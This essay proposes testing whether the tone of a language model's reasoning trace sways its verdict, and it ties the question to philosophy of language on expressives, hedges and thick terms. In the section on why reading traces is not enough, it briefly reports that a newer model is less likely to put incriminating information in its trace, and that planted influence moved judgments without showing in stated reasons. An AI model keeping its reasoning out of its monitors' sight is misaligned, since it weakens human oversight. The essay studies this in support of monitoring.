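# Neutral paraphrase tests of evaluative language in language model reasoning traces

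## What a neutral paraphrase test does

A neutral paraphrase test checks whether the tone of a language model's written reasoning affects the decision that follows. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the reasoning trace, and when the task calls for a judgment, the final answer is the verdict. Traces contain facts and calculations, but also hedges ("perhaps"), loaded words ("scheme" instead of "plan") and expressions of feeling. A researcher rewrites the sentences containing such language so that they state the same facts without the attitude, gives the altered trace back to the model, and sees whether the verdict changes.

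In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) put paraphrased traces back into a model, but they were looking for information hidden in the phrasing and did not try to remove attitudes. Nobody appears to have published the complete test for evaluative wording, so the evidence so far comes from experiments that carried out part of it or a similar test.

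### The trace and the verdict

A language model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, in a room with a whiteboard. Between resets the person can read the board and add one word, so only what is on the board carries over.

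A model conditions on its trace in the sense that its probabilities for the next token depend on the text already there, including text the model produced. Changing a word in the trace changes the input to every later computation and may change the result, though many words make no difference.

Researchers can treat the verdict as a probability. Lanham and colleagues appended a request for the final answer to each trace and recorded the model's probabilities for the tokens that stood for the possible answers. This is more sensitive than comparing printed answers, because an edit that lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.70 to 0.55 will most likely leave the printed answer unchanged. If the model continues reasoning after the edit, the researcher can run it many times and count the verdicts.

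In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how sentences in a model's reasoning affected a hiring decision. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and they chose eight prompts on which its answers varied from run to run. The effect of a sentence was the probability of "yes" just after the model wrote it minus the probability just before, averaged over similar sentences in many traces. On one résumé, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points. A similar complaint, "So maybe he's overqualified", raised the chance by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four other résumés. These effects are small, and each combines the effects of a sentence's facts and its tone.

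### Dana's application

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. The model has to recommend either rejecting or interviewing an applicant named Dana, and its trace includes the sentence "Dana shamelessly hid a previous job, which is clearly damning."

"Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" is a neutral version that keeps the claim of intent. It removes the scorn in "shamelessly", the extra emphasis in "clearly" and the condemnation in "damning". To hide a job is to leave it off on purpose, and a recruiter with no strong feelings about Dana could reasonably care about that. "Dana did not list a previous job" is a bad paraphrase because it omits the intent, and people also leave jobs off applications because they forget or because the form asks only about the last five years.

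Suppose a model gives rejection a probability of 0.80 after the original sentence, 0.75 after "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" and 0.50 after "Dana did not list a previous job". A researcher who tried only the version without "deliberately" would report that neutral wording lowered the probability by 30 percentage points. But 25 of those points come from removing the fact that the omission was deliberate, and a screening model should respond to facts. The remaining 5 points may come from tone, but they might also come from rewording alone, so the test needs a control paraphrase that changes as many words but keeps the attitude.

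"Hid" combines a description and a judgment, and philosophers dispute whether the two can always be separated. "Damning" expresses condemnation, but it can also be read as a claim that the omission settles the case. On that reading, a rewriter who deletes the word also deletes a step of the argument.

### The test in five steps

1. Collect traces. The researcher runs the model on many applications, saves each trace with its verdict, and splits the traces into steps of about one sentence. Only raw traces will do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a provider's summary of a trace may drop hedging and self-correction, which is part of the very wording under test. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, OpenAI's reasoning models return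 summaries only, while Anthropic's interface has settings for raw, summarized and omitted reasoning. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, avoid the problem.

2. Mark the evaluative wording. In Dana's case this means "shamelessly", "clearly" and "damning", with a note that "hid" is part fact and part judgment.

3. Rewrite the marked steps, keeping everything that bears on whether they are true. The result here is "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job."

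4. Put the steps back. The application, the instructions and the earlier steps stay exactly as they were, and the rewritten sentence takes the place of the original. The researcher then either asks for the verdict at once or lets the model continue its reasoning. A model that continues can build on the new sentence, but it can also write "hid" again two lines later.

5. Compare verdicts. Over the whole set of applications, the researcher compares the probability of rejection after the original, the neutral version and the control, and counts how often the verdict itself flips.

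### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the verdict depends only on content. In that case, p(reject | q, T) and p(reject | q, N) should be equal, apart from the disturbance that any rewording causes, where q is the application and instructions, T is the original trace and N is the trace with neutral steps. The other hypothesis is that the wording has an effect of its own, so a gap remains after the researcher allows for that disturbance.

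Someone auditing the company's hiring would want to know whether the wording of a trace affects the verdict or only its content does. If only the content matters, the auditor can ignore the evaluative words and check whether Dana left out the job and whether anything shows that Dana meant to. Harsh language could still be a useful symptom, since a model may tend to produce it when it is about to reject an applicant, but removing it would not change the verdict. If the wording has its own effect, two applicants with the same omission can get different verdicts because one trace says "hid" and the other says "left out". An auditor who checked only the factual claims would find nothing wrong with either trace.

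The nearest evidence from hiring concerns summaries. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, each with three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different races and genders. The factual sentences changed little between names, but the assessments occasionally differed a good deal. Two of the four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored the candidates out of ten from either the résumés or the summaries. For most résumés, scores varied between names about as much with the summaries as with the résumés. But in the tenth of cases where the assessments differed most in how much initiative they credited to the candidate, 15.2% had gaps of two points or more when the models scored the summaries, against 7.2% when they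 scored the résumés. The models scored complete summaries, including the three factual sentences as well as the assessment.

This gives the second hypothesis some plausibility but does not settle the matter for traces. The scoring model receives a summary in a fresh prompt, not as reasoning it has just written, and the assessments differed in which duties they mentioned as well as in tone.

A finding of no difference would be ambiguous too. The model may have settled on its verdict before it reached the sentence about the hidden job, and then neither the facts in that sentence nor its tone would matter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short after every sentence and forced an answer each time. On problems in mathematics, logic and science, the model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, often well before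 the end. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it the jump often came after only 13 to 23% of the trace. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it came later, at 43 to 68%. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the jump, with the rest cut away, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs. The same damage to the text after the jump left the answer standing in 95%. Much of that later text consisted of hedging and rechecking, which a reader would naturally take for real doubt. (The researchers had set aside traces in which the reasoning barely raised the model's confidence, so these figures describe cases where the trace did some work.)

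Dana's two paraphrases are a partial safeguard. If adding or removing "deliberately" also leaves the verdict unchanged, the model is probably not using the sentence, and the result is not evidence about tone.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

People who oversee AI systems read traces because monitoring only actions and final outputs works less well. In the experiments in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw a model's trace did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The newest models are harder to oversee this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind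 about their own models.

A trace is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness differs from influence because, as Macar and colleagues note, the text of a trace can affect what a model does without explaining what goes on inside it. *State over Tokens* illustrates this with a program that works out a sequence of numbers, adds ten to each one before writing it down, and subtracts ten when it needs the number again. The program needs the written numbers to work, but a reader who took them at face value would get every number wrong.

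Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how badly people misread real traces, using 15 grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote one trace per problem, 30 in all. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They switched off the randomness in the models so that only the deletion could account for a change. They used a separate model to compare meanings and left out borderline cases.

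They built 50 multiple-choice questions from the results. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants had to pick that one. As a hint, they saw the opening of the sentence the model wrote when that one was deleted. The 80 participants spoke English as their first language, had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for a high score.

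Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of these questions (42% in the paper's abstract). Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, for Qwen3-32B's.

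In one question, DeepSeek-R1 had calculated a total of $64 for 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The most popular answer for what caused this was a sentence that calculated the discount, but the actual cause was the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight on to state the total.

That is a striking case of contentless words changing what follows, but I would not conclude much from it alone. When two continuations are almost equally probable, deleting anything can change which one is more probable, and with randomness off, the model then produces a different sentence. Some of the influences that participants missed may be accidents of this sort. The study also measured changes in later sentences rather than in final answers, and it removed whole sentences, so it did not separate the effect of their tone from the effect of their facts. It gives good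 reason to distrust a reader's sense of which sentence led to which, but it does not show what rewording a sentence would do.

Reading explanations can still be useful. In the user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people were better at predicting a model's next answer when its explanation stated a criterion that the model then applied. Persuasive explanations that lacked such a criterion could mislead them.

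Evaluative wording may influence a judgment even when no criterion is stated. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), models passed judgments along a chain, and one model received comments containing planted claims. Of the reasons it gave, 95.1% repeated none of those claims, yet the accompanying judgments still moved in the planted direction. The reasons also became more negative in tone in 28 of 32 cases. An auditor looking for the planted claims would have missed the influence almost every time. Only editing the tone could show whether it helped move the judgments or just accompanied them.

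## Content and attitude in the philosophy of language and ethics

A neutral paraphrase is possible only if the attitude in a sentence can be removed without changing the content. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether this can be done, mostly using moral words, insults and swearing as examples, and it is easier with some words than with others. "Damn" can be deleted without changing the content, but an argument may depend on the word "wrong", and the attitude in "cruel" may be inseparable from its content. Deleting "perhaps" also changes the attitude, because it makes the claim stronger.

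The same arguments affect how to interpret a changed verdict. Suppose a model is deciding whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and its verdict changes after a researcher edits one step of the trace. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on whether the edit removed a reason or only an attitude.

### Frege's colouring

The logician Gottlob Frege wanted to separate the part of a sentence that matters to proof from everything else the sentence conveys. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he calls the first part the thought and the rest the colouring. The thought is what a person can accept as true or reject as false, so it corresponds to the content of a step in a trace.

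Frege also held that two sentences express the same thought when anyone who recognizes either one as true must immediately recognize the other as true. He called such sentences equipollent. This is a strict standard for a neutral paraphrase. Someone who accepts either the original step or the rewritten one should not have to go back to the file before accepting the other.

Frege's best-known example is the pair "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night." Soutif (2022), in *Meaning, Colouring, and Logic*, reconstructs his argument that they express the same thought. If "cur" added a second thought, that the speaker has a low opinion of the dog, the speaker would be asserting both thoughts, and the sentence would be false whenever the speaker secretly adored the dog. But if the dog howled all night, the sentence is not false. A speaker who adores the dog has only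 given a false impression, like someone who puts on a sad voice.

If Frege is right, "dog" is a perfect neutral paraphrase of "cur", and someone who would rule against the dog's owner after reading "cur" but not after reading "dog" has made a mistake.

Soutif accepts the argument but doubts the example. If "dog" and "cur" had the same content, an owner who replied "That dog is not a cur" would be contradicting themselves, but they are not. A follower of Frege could answer that the owner is rejecting the word, as people do when they say "He's not a cop, he's a police officer" without denying what his job is. That answer works less well for another of Soutif's sentences, "Some dogs are curs", which seems to distinguish curs from other dogs. The most likely explanation is that "cur" also describes a scruffy or ill-bred dog, and Frege himself wrote that the word suggests a rough-looking one.

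Loaded terms in traces raise the same difficulty. "Scheme" is a disapproving word for a plan, but schemes are usually also secret or devious, and a rewriter who substitutes "plan" loses that information. McCready (2010), in *Varieties of conventional implicature*, built a logic in which a single expression can have both a descriptive and an expressive part, which suits "scheme" better than Frege's treatment does. Soutif's sentences suggest checking whether "It was a plan but not a scheme" makes a factual point. If it does, "plan" leaves out part of what "scheme" describes.

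Frege (1948), in *Sense and Reference*, a translation of an 1892 paper, describes the colouring in poetry as not objective, because each reader has to supply it from the poet's hints. If this is true of tone in general, wording that affects one model may not affect another, and a result from one model would be weak evidence about others.

### Emotive meaning

In the 1930s the emotivists applied a similar idea to ethics. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money." Adding "wrongly" is like saying the second sentence in a tone of horror. On this view, "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact and is neither true nor false. Ayer distinguished this from the view that moral sentences report the speaker's feelings. "I disapprove of stealing" is a report, which is false if the speaker is lying,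 but he held that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it.

Charles Stevenson's version, in a 1937 paper and the 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, puts more emphasis on the audience. "This is wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well." A word has emotive meaning if its history of use has given it a tendency to express or arouse feelings. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree in attitude, and each can use emotive words to try to change the other's attitude.

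Stevenson also noticed that only some emotive meaning depends on descriptive meaning. "The landlord forged an invoice" contains no especially abusive word, but most readers will think worse of the landlord because they disapprove of forgery. Changing this to "The landlord prepared an invoice" would remove the disapproval by leaving out the fact that caused it. A neutral paraphrase has to remove the attitude that the wording adds but keep the facts, even when readers react to them.

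For Ayer, then, every moral step has a neutral paraphrase, which is easy to find by deleting the moral word and keeping the facts. A reasoner who changes a moral verdict after such a deletion has made no factual error, because on this view the verdict never stated a fact. Ayer could fault the change only for clashing with the reasoner's other attitudes. Stevenson would expect verdicts to change, because emotive words are used partly to influence people. He would call the change persuasion and deny that either wording proved anything.

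### Geach's embedding argument

Peter Geach attacked this whole approach in a 1965 paper, *Assertion*. His own example concerned tormenting the cat, but philosophers now usually discuss a version about lying:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid, since anyone who accepts the first two lines is committed to the third. Suppose "wrong" means what the emotivists thought, so that to call lying wrong is to condemn it. Someone who asserts line 1 then condemns lying, but someone who asserts line 2 does not thereby condemn it, because even a person who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept line 2. So "lying is wrong" would have one meaning in line 1 and another, or none, in the first half of line 2.

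An argument is not valid if its key phrase changes meaning partway through. If the first bank is beside a river and the second cashes checks, "The bank is muddy; if the bank is muddy, its customers will complain" gives no reason to expect complaints. Since the argument about lying is valid, the phrase must mean the same in both lines, and its meaning cannot be the condemnation, which is present in only one of them. Geach credited Frege with the point that a person can put forward the same thought with or without asserting it, so philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem.

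Like "if" clauses, the sentences "Lying is not wrong", "Is lying wrong?" and "Either lying is wrong or my parents misled me" can use "wrong" without condemning lying. Real exclamations cannot be used this way, which is why "If ouch, then call a doctor" is not a sentence. The linguist Roman Jakobson, quoted in the handbook chapter *Expressive meaning*, described interjections as "not components but equivalents of sentences". In *Expression and Meaning*, Bar-On notes that opponents of expressivism have repeatedly appealed to this sort of mismatch between what is merely expressive and what is linguistically meaningful.

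Traces contain a lot of reasoning in Geach's form. In the deposit case, a model might write "If it was wrong to charge for old damage, the tenant should get the money back", then "It was wrong to charge for old damage", and then decide for the tenant. A rewriter following Ayer would change the second step to "The landlord charged for old damage", which removes a premise that the researcher treated as tone. Nothing in the trace now establishes the first half of the conditional, so the conditional no longer supports a decision for the tenant, and the model makes no mistake if it decides for the landlord.

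### Expressivist replies

Expressivists, the emotivists' successors, still hold that moral sentences express attitudes, and they have spent decades trying to explain why Geach's argument is valid.

R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that the problem is not special to moral words. "The door is open" is not an assertion either when it comes after "if". Understanding a conditional means knowing that someone who affirms it and its first half may go on to affirm its second half, and the same rule applies to moral conditionals. Hare's reply explains how people use conditionals, but not what attitude a person has in accepting one.

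In the 1984 book *Spreading the Word*, Simon Blackburn proposed that the conditional expresses an attitude toward a combination of attitudes. On this view, line 2 expresses disapproval of anyone who disapproves of lying but does not disapprove of getting a little brother to lie. A person who accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3 therefore has a combination of attitudes that they disapprove of. Critics, including Crispin Wright and Mark van Roojen, replied that having attitudes one disapproves of is a moral fault, perhaps like hypocrisy, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a logical mistake.

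Allan Gibbard's 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* offers a more mathematical answer. Take all the pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a complete way the world might be and n is a complete system of norms. A factual sentence rules out some values of w. A moral sentence rules out pairs according to what n forbids. Let L be the set of pairs in which n forbids lying, and B the set in which n forbids getting your brother to lie. The conditional allows every pair that is outside L or inside B. Someone who accepts both premises is left with

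L ∩ (not-L ∪ B) = L ∩ B,

and every member of L ∩ B is a member of B. The conclusion follows by ordinary set theory, although none of the sentences is purely factual.

Expressivists must still say which attitudes the sets stand for. Nicholas Unwin illustrated the difficulty in 1999 with three sentences: "Jon does not think lying is wrong," "Jon thinks lying is not wrong," and "Jon thinks not lying is wrong." If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, "Jon disapproves of lying" has only two places for a "not." "Jon does not disapprove of lying" translates the first sentence and "Jon disapproves of not lying" translates the third, which leaves the second without a translation. An expressivist can say that the second sentence ascribes a further attitude, such as tolerance of lying, but must then explain, not just assert, why tolerating and disapproving of the same thing is inconsistent.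 Mark Schroeder worked out a detailed repair in his 2008 book *Being For* and concluded that its drawbacks made expressivism hard to believe.

Other philosophers argued more simply that if calling a sentence true only repeats it, then "Lying is wrong" can be true like any other sentence, and can follow "if" for the same reason. James Dreier objected that grammar alone does not explain how a word works after "if". In his example, people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". This has the grammar of a statement, but nobody knows what "If Bob is hiyo, lock the door" would mean.

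Both sides of this dispute accept that a step that calls something wrong can be a premise. Geach thought that "wrong" contributes the same content everywhere it appears. Modern expressivists think that it expresses an attitude, but they have built their theories so that the attitude plays the logical role that content would. Whichever side is right, a researcher who removes the word has to check whether a later step depended on it.

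### Expressives

Swear words seem more likely to express pure attitude. David Kaplan gave them a semantics in *The meaning of ouch and oops* (1999). He asked when a speaker uses "ouch" correctly, rather than what the word refers to, and answered that it is roughly when the speaker is in pain. "I am in pain" describes the pain and "ouch" expresses it, but a hearer can get the same information from either.

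The rule for "damn" in "that damn Kaplan", as Soutif presents it, is that the speaker must have a derogatory attitude toward Kaplan. Nothing else about the world has to be so. Frege's view would then seem to imply that "damn" makes no difference to logic. Kaplan answered with two inferences:

1. That damn Kaplan was promoted; therefore, Kaplan was promoted.
2. Kaplan was promoted; therefore, that damn Kaplan was promoted.

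The inference from "That damn Kaplan was promoted" to "Kaplan was promoted" looks valid. The reverse inference does not, because a person who accepts the premise may have nothing against Kaplan. But if truth depends only on the promotion, the conclusion is true whenever the premise is in both inferences. "Alas" produces the same pattern.

Kaplan's explanation uses sets of contexts, where a context includes a speaker, a time and a state of the world. Let P be the contexts in which Kaplan got the promotion and D the contexts in which the speaker despises Kaplan. The neutral sentence is correct throughout P. The sentence with "damn" is correct in both respects, or "true-plus", only in P ∩ D. The first inference holds because every context in P ∩ D is in P, but the second fails because some contexts in P are outside D.

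Kaplan also defined validity without the word "true", so that an inference is valid if the conclusion contains no information that the premises lack. Soutif objects that this is too loose, because "not A, therefore A" would arguably pass. The objection works only if information is something like an amount. On the set-based picture, "not A" and "A" have no contexts in common, so the inference fails, as it should.

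A defender of Frege can reply that Kaplan is addressing a different question. Frege thought that which distinctions matter depends on one's purpose, and the logician's purpose is truth. Soutif slightly favors Kaplan, because a theory of logic ought to explain people's sense that the second inference is bad. The useful result for the test is the asymmetry between removing "damn" and adding it. Changing "that damn landlord" to "the landlord" adds no information, so anyone who accepted the original step can accept the rewritten one, whereas inserting "damn" into a neutral trace adds information about the writer's attitude.

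### Negation, "if" and a second dimension of meaning

Christopher Potts gave the most influential general theory. Potts (2006), in *Into the conventional-implicature dimension*, argues that some words contribute to a dimension of meaning separate from the main claim. For example, in "I've just realised I've got to work out my bloody sales tax", the descriptive part is about tax, and "bloody" conveys the speaker's heightened emotional state.

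The second dimension differs from the descriptive one in two ways. If someone answers "No, that's wrong", people take them to be denying only the descriptive part. A sentence can also convey the second part without asserting the main claim. For example, someone who denies that Archie is "a zombie but also a first-rate jazz musician" denies that both descriptions fit him, but still conveys that zombies are not usually good at jazz.

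"Damn" behaves the same way. "The damn landlord did not return the deposit" expresses irritation with the landlord, and so does "If the damn landlord returned the deposit, the tenant has no claim." By contrast, "If it was wrong to charge for old damage, the tenant should get the money back" expresses no condemnation of the charge. A rewriter can therefore roughly sort words by checking whether the attitude toward this landlord or this charge remains under "not" and "if". If it remains, the word probably adds stance that the argument does not use. If it disappears, the word contributes to the claim, and deleting it will change the argument.

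An evaluative word in a report of someone else's view may express the speaker's attitude or that person's. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, describes how "that damn bastard John" in many cases conveys the speaker's own low opinion of John, however deeply it is embedded in a sentence. But as Soutif points out, "B believes that that cur howled the whole night" can express either the speaker's disdain or B's. A trace that reads "The tenant thinks the damn landlord forged the invoice" has the same ambiguity. If the irritation is the tenant's, it may bear on the case, for example on how much weight to give the tenant's testimony.

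The philosopher Kent Bach has challenged the second dimension with reports of speech. Suppose Marv says "Shaq is huge but he is agile", and someone reports, "Marv said that Shaq is huge and that he is agile." The report leaves something out, so Bach concludes that the contrast was part of what Marv said. The objection has less force when applied to "damn", but it is a reason not to treat every small word as colouring. In a trace, the "but" in "The invoice is dated March, but the tenant left in January" may mark the conflict on which the verdict depends.

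Potts's *The expressive dimension* treats expressives as actions that change the context. The theory represents how one person feels about another as ⟨a I b⟩, where a and b are people or things and I is an interval between −1 and 1. Intervals nearer −1 indicate hostility, and those nearer 1 indicate warmth. A neutral relationship has the whole range as its interval, which an expressive narrows or shifts. This explains why people can use "damn" three times in a sentence and sound angrier each time, whereas describing Lance Armstrong as a cyclist twice is redundant.

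Potts also holds that expressives are descriptively ineffable, meaning that speakers are never quite satisfied with a paraphrase of "damn" or "bastard" in plain descriptive words. "I dislike Kaplan" is close to "that damn Kaplan" but loses something. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) objects that "the", "but" and "however" are also hard to paraphrase, so ineffability does not distinguish a special kind of meaning. *The Ineffable Case of Expressives* (2022) treats ineffability as the most important property of expressives. Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, argues that majoratives, the praising counterparts of expressives, can be paraphrased without this loss.

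Ineffability causes little trouble for a neutral paraphrase. The rewriter has to delete the attitude, and can delete "damn" without translating it. Ineffability causes more trouble for the control, the stance-preserving paraphrase. If Potts is right, a rewriter cannot turn "that damn landlord" into "the landlord, whom I dislike" and count the attitude as preserved. The replacement has to be another expressive, such as "that bloody landlord", and the rewriter then has to judge whether the two are equally strong.

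Other accounts explain expressives without a second dimension of meaning. *Expressive presuppositions* treats "damn" as presupposing something about the speaker's state of mind, which using the word automatically makes acceptable. Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore attribute the effect of slurs to the word's sound or spelling instead of its meaning. The *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* published a symposium on their book in 2025. Both presupposition theories and Potts's theory imply that the factual claim stays when the test deletes the expressive. If Stojnić and Lepore are right, a slur should have its effect even when a trace only quotes someone else's use of it.

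A model that changes its verdict when "damn" is removed from its reasoning trace has usually made a mistake, but there is an exception that neither Frege nor Kaplan had reason to consider. When a colleague says "that damn landlord", you learn that your colleague has a low opinion of the landlord, perhaps from dealings you know nothing about. A model reading its own trace has the same file it had three steps ago, so if it treats its earlier irritation as a further reason against the landlord, it is counting the same evidence twice. But the irritation might reflect something in the file that the model picked up and never wrote down. In that case "damn" is a crude record of that information, and relying on it could be reasonable.

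### Thick terms

"Cruel", "brutal", "courageous" and "lewd" describe things and also seem to evaluate them. In 1985, Bernard Williams popularized the name "thick" for the concepts behind such words, in contrast to "thin" ones such as "good" and "wrong". Hare thought that a thick term's descriptive meaning could be separated from the attitude it expresses. John McDowell argued against this in his 1981 paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*.

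McDowell argued that we should doubt whether evaluative words always have a descriptive part that can be isolated. The word "cruel" illustrates his argument. If it had such a part, an outsider who had no idea why anyone minds cruelty could learn that part alone and then pick out new cases as well as the people who do mind. But people call many different things cruel, such as a beating, a joke at a funeral, refusing to speak to a child for a week, or giving someone hope of a job that has already gone. Described without reference to why they matter, these have no obvious feature in common that kinder acts lack, so the outsider would have no way to get from a list of past cases to new ones.

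On his view, an outsider must understand the disapproval of cruelty to use the word "cruel", but need not share it. A language model's skill with the word is not a counterexample, since the model learned from text written by people who understood that disapproval.

Blackburn replied that the argument proves little against those who separate description from attitude. The things people find funny have no common descriptive shape, but being funny may still be nothing more than causing a certain reaction. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested instead, in 2009, that a thick term might mean something like "wrong because of some feature of this general kind", where the word specifies the kind but not the exact feature. An outsider would then need moral judgment to apply the term, as McDowell thought, but its meaning would still divide into a description and a thin evaluation.

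In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen denied that the evaluation is part of the meaning. His best cases are words that some people find objectionable. Someone who sees nothing bad in open displays of sexuality will avoid saying "The show was lewd", but will usually also avoid "The show was not lewd" and "Was the show lewd?", because all three suggest that lewdness is bad. If badness were part of what "lewd" means, the negation should cancel that suggestion and the question should suspend it. Väyrynen concluded that the evaluation arises from how people normally use the word in conversation. "Cruel" is a harder case for this view, because almost nobody objects to the word, and "cruel but in no way bad" sounds close to a contradiction.

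Embedding a thick term, for example in a conditional, separates two attitudes that the simple sorting rule treats as one. Someone who says "If the eviction was cruel, the tenant deserves compensation" does not condemn the eviction but still suggests that cruelty in general is bad. Removing "cruel" from a trace may remove the judgment of this eviction, the suggestion that cruelty is bad, or both.

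The theories have different implications for the test. Väyrynen's view implies that a neutral paraphrase exists in principle, though English may have no single word for it. On his view, a reasoner whose verdict changes when the evaluation is removed is reacting to something outside the meaning of the step. For Hare or Blackburn, the paraphrase must keep the descriptive part of the meaning. Elstein and Hurka's account allows description and evaluation to be separated but treats the evaluation as part of the content, so removing it removes part of the claim. If McDowell is right, any neutral substitute will misclassify some cases, and a changed verdict may mean only that the model has missed a reason.

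McDowell's argument, however, is about a word's use across all cases, while a researcher usually has to paraphrase only one case, which doesn't require defining the word. For example, "The eviction was cruel" might become "The landlord changed the locks in January while the tenant was in the hospital." This edit replaces a classification with the grounds for it and adds facts that the original didn't state. If the verdict changes, the added facts may have caused the change. If the tenancy rules mention cruelty, the edit has also removed the word that connects the facts to the rule.

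### Hedges and boosters

J. O. Urmson's 1952 paper *Parenthetical Verbs* discusses "I think", "I believe", "I suppose" and similar phrases, which can appear at the start of a sentence ("I suppose the landlord has the receipts") or in the middle ("The landlord, I suppose, has the receipts"). Urmson observed that in the middle of the sentence, the speaker uses the phrase to signal how far the listener should rely on the statement about the receipts, not to report an episode of supposing. Adverbs such as "probably" can do the same, and Urmson connected them with "unfortunately", which signals how to take a statement emotionally.

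On this account, the content of "The landlord, I suppose, has the receipts" is that the landlord has the receipts. Deleting "I suppose" preserves that content but does not give a neutral paraphrase, because the bare sentence expresses full commitment. A rewriter who removes contempt can stop at a point between contempt and praise, but a plain statement is near the top of the scale of commitment, not in the middle.

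"It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, and a common explanation is that people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it. "It's raining, I think, but I don't know that it is" sounds fine. In later work on hedged assertion, Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk used such contrasts to argue that a hedge lowers the epistemic standing a speaker claims. So if a model becomes more confident about the receipts when "I suppose" is removed, it has responded sensibly to a stronger statement, and the researcher has no evidence of a mistake. To keep the strength constant, the researcher has to replace the hedge with the writer's reason for being unsure, as in "The landlord mentioned receipts but did not attach them."

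Some hedges change what a sentence claims rather than how committed the speaker is to it. In a 1982 study of conversations between doctors, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk distinguished these hedges, such as "sort of" and "roughly", from phrases such as "I think". "The damage cost roughly $400" can be true when "The damage cost $400" is false, so "roughly" is part of the content and a neutral paraphrase must keep it.

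"Might" is the most disputed case. On the standard view, which goes back to Angelika Kratzer's work in the 1970s, "The landlord might have the receipts" describes a body of evidence and is true if that evidence does not rule out that the landlord has them. A neutral paraphrase would then be "Nothing in the file rules out that the landlord has the receipts." But the rewriter has to choose which evidence is meant, because the original sentence does not specify it. The file, the tenant's knowledge and everything a court could find out would each give a different claim.

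Seth Yalcin raised a deeper problem in 2007 for the view that "might" describes somebody's evidence. "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is" makes sense, because there are plenty of situations like that, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" does not. If "might" described somebody's evidence, the second request should be as easy to follow as the first. Yalcin explains the difference by proposing that "might" sets a condition on a state of mind. Someone accepts "it might not be raining" if at least one of the possibilities they leave open is dry, and accepts "it is raining" if all of them are wet. No set of possibilities can meet both conditions, so nobody can suppose both at once.

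On Yalcin's account, "might" is therefore closer to an expression of uncertainty than to a report about evidence. Unlike "damn", it works normally after "if" and affects which inferences are valid. If Yalcin is right, the paraphrase about the file is a different claim that suits many of the same occasions but can fail inside suppositions. On both views, a model makes no mistake if it stops treating the receipts as an open possibility after someone deletes "might".

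Boosters, which strengthen a claim, are easier to remove than hedges. Chris Barker and Gina Taranto asked in 2003 why anyone would say "It is clear that Abby is a doctor", since the sentence seems to add no fact about Abby. They answered that the speaker is saying the evidence is good enough to settle the matter. "Clearly" in the trace about Dana's job application may therefore be a claim that no more checking is needed, though the word is more often used for emphasis. Deleting it reduces commitment only slightly, because the plain statement that remains is already firm.

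### What it takes for a model to have an attitude

Kaplan's rule for "damn" requires the speaker to have the attitude the word expresses. If a language model has no attitudes, then "that damn landlord" in a trace cannot be true-plus, whatever the landlord did. The paraphrase test does not depend on whether models have attitudes, because it examines the stance the wording conveys and what happens when the wording changes. But the test is not enough to show that the model itself disapproves of the landlord.

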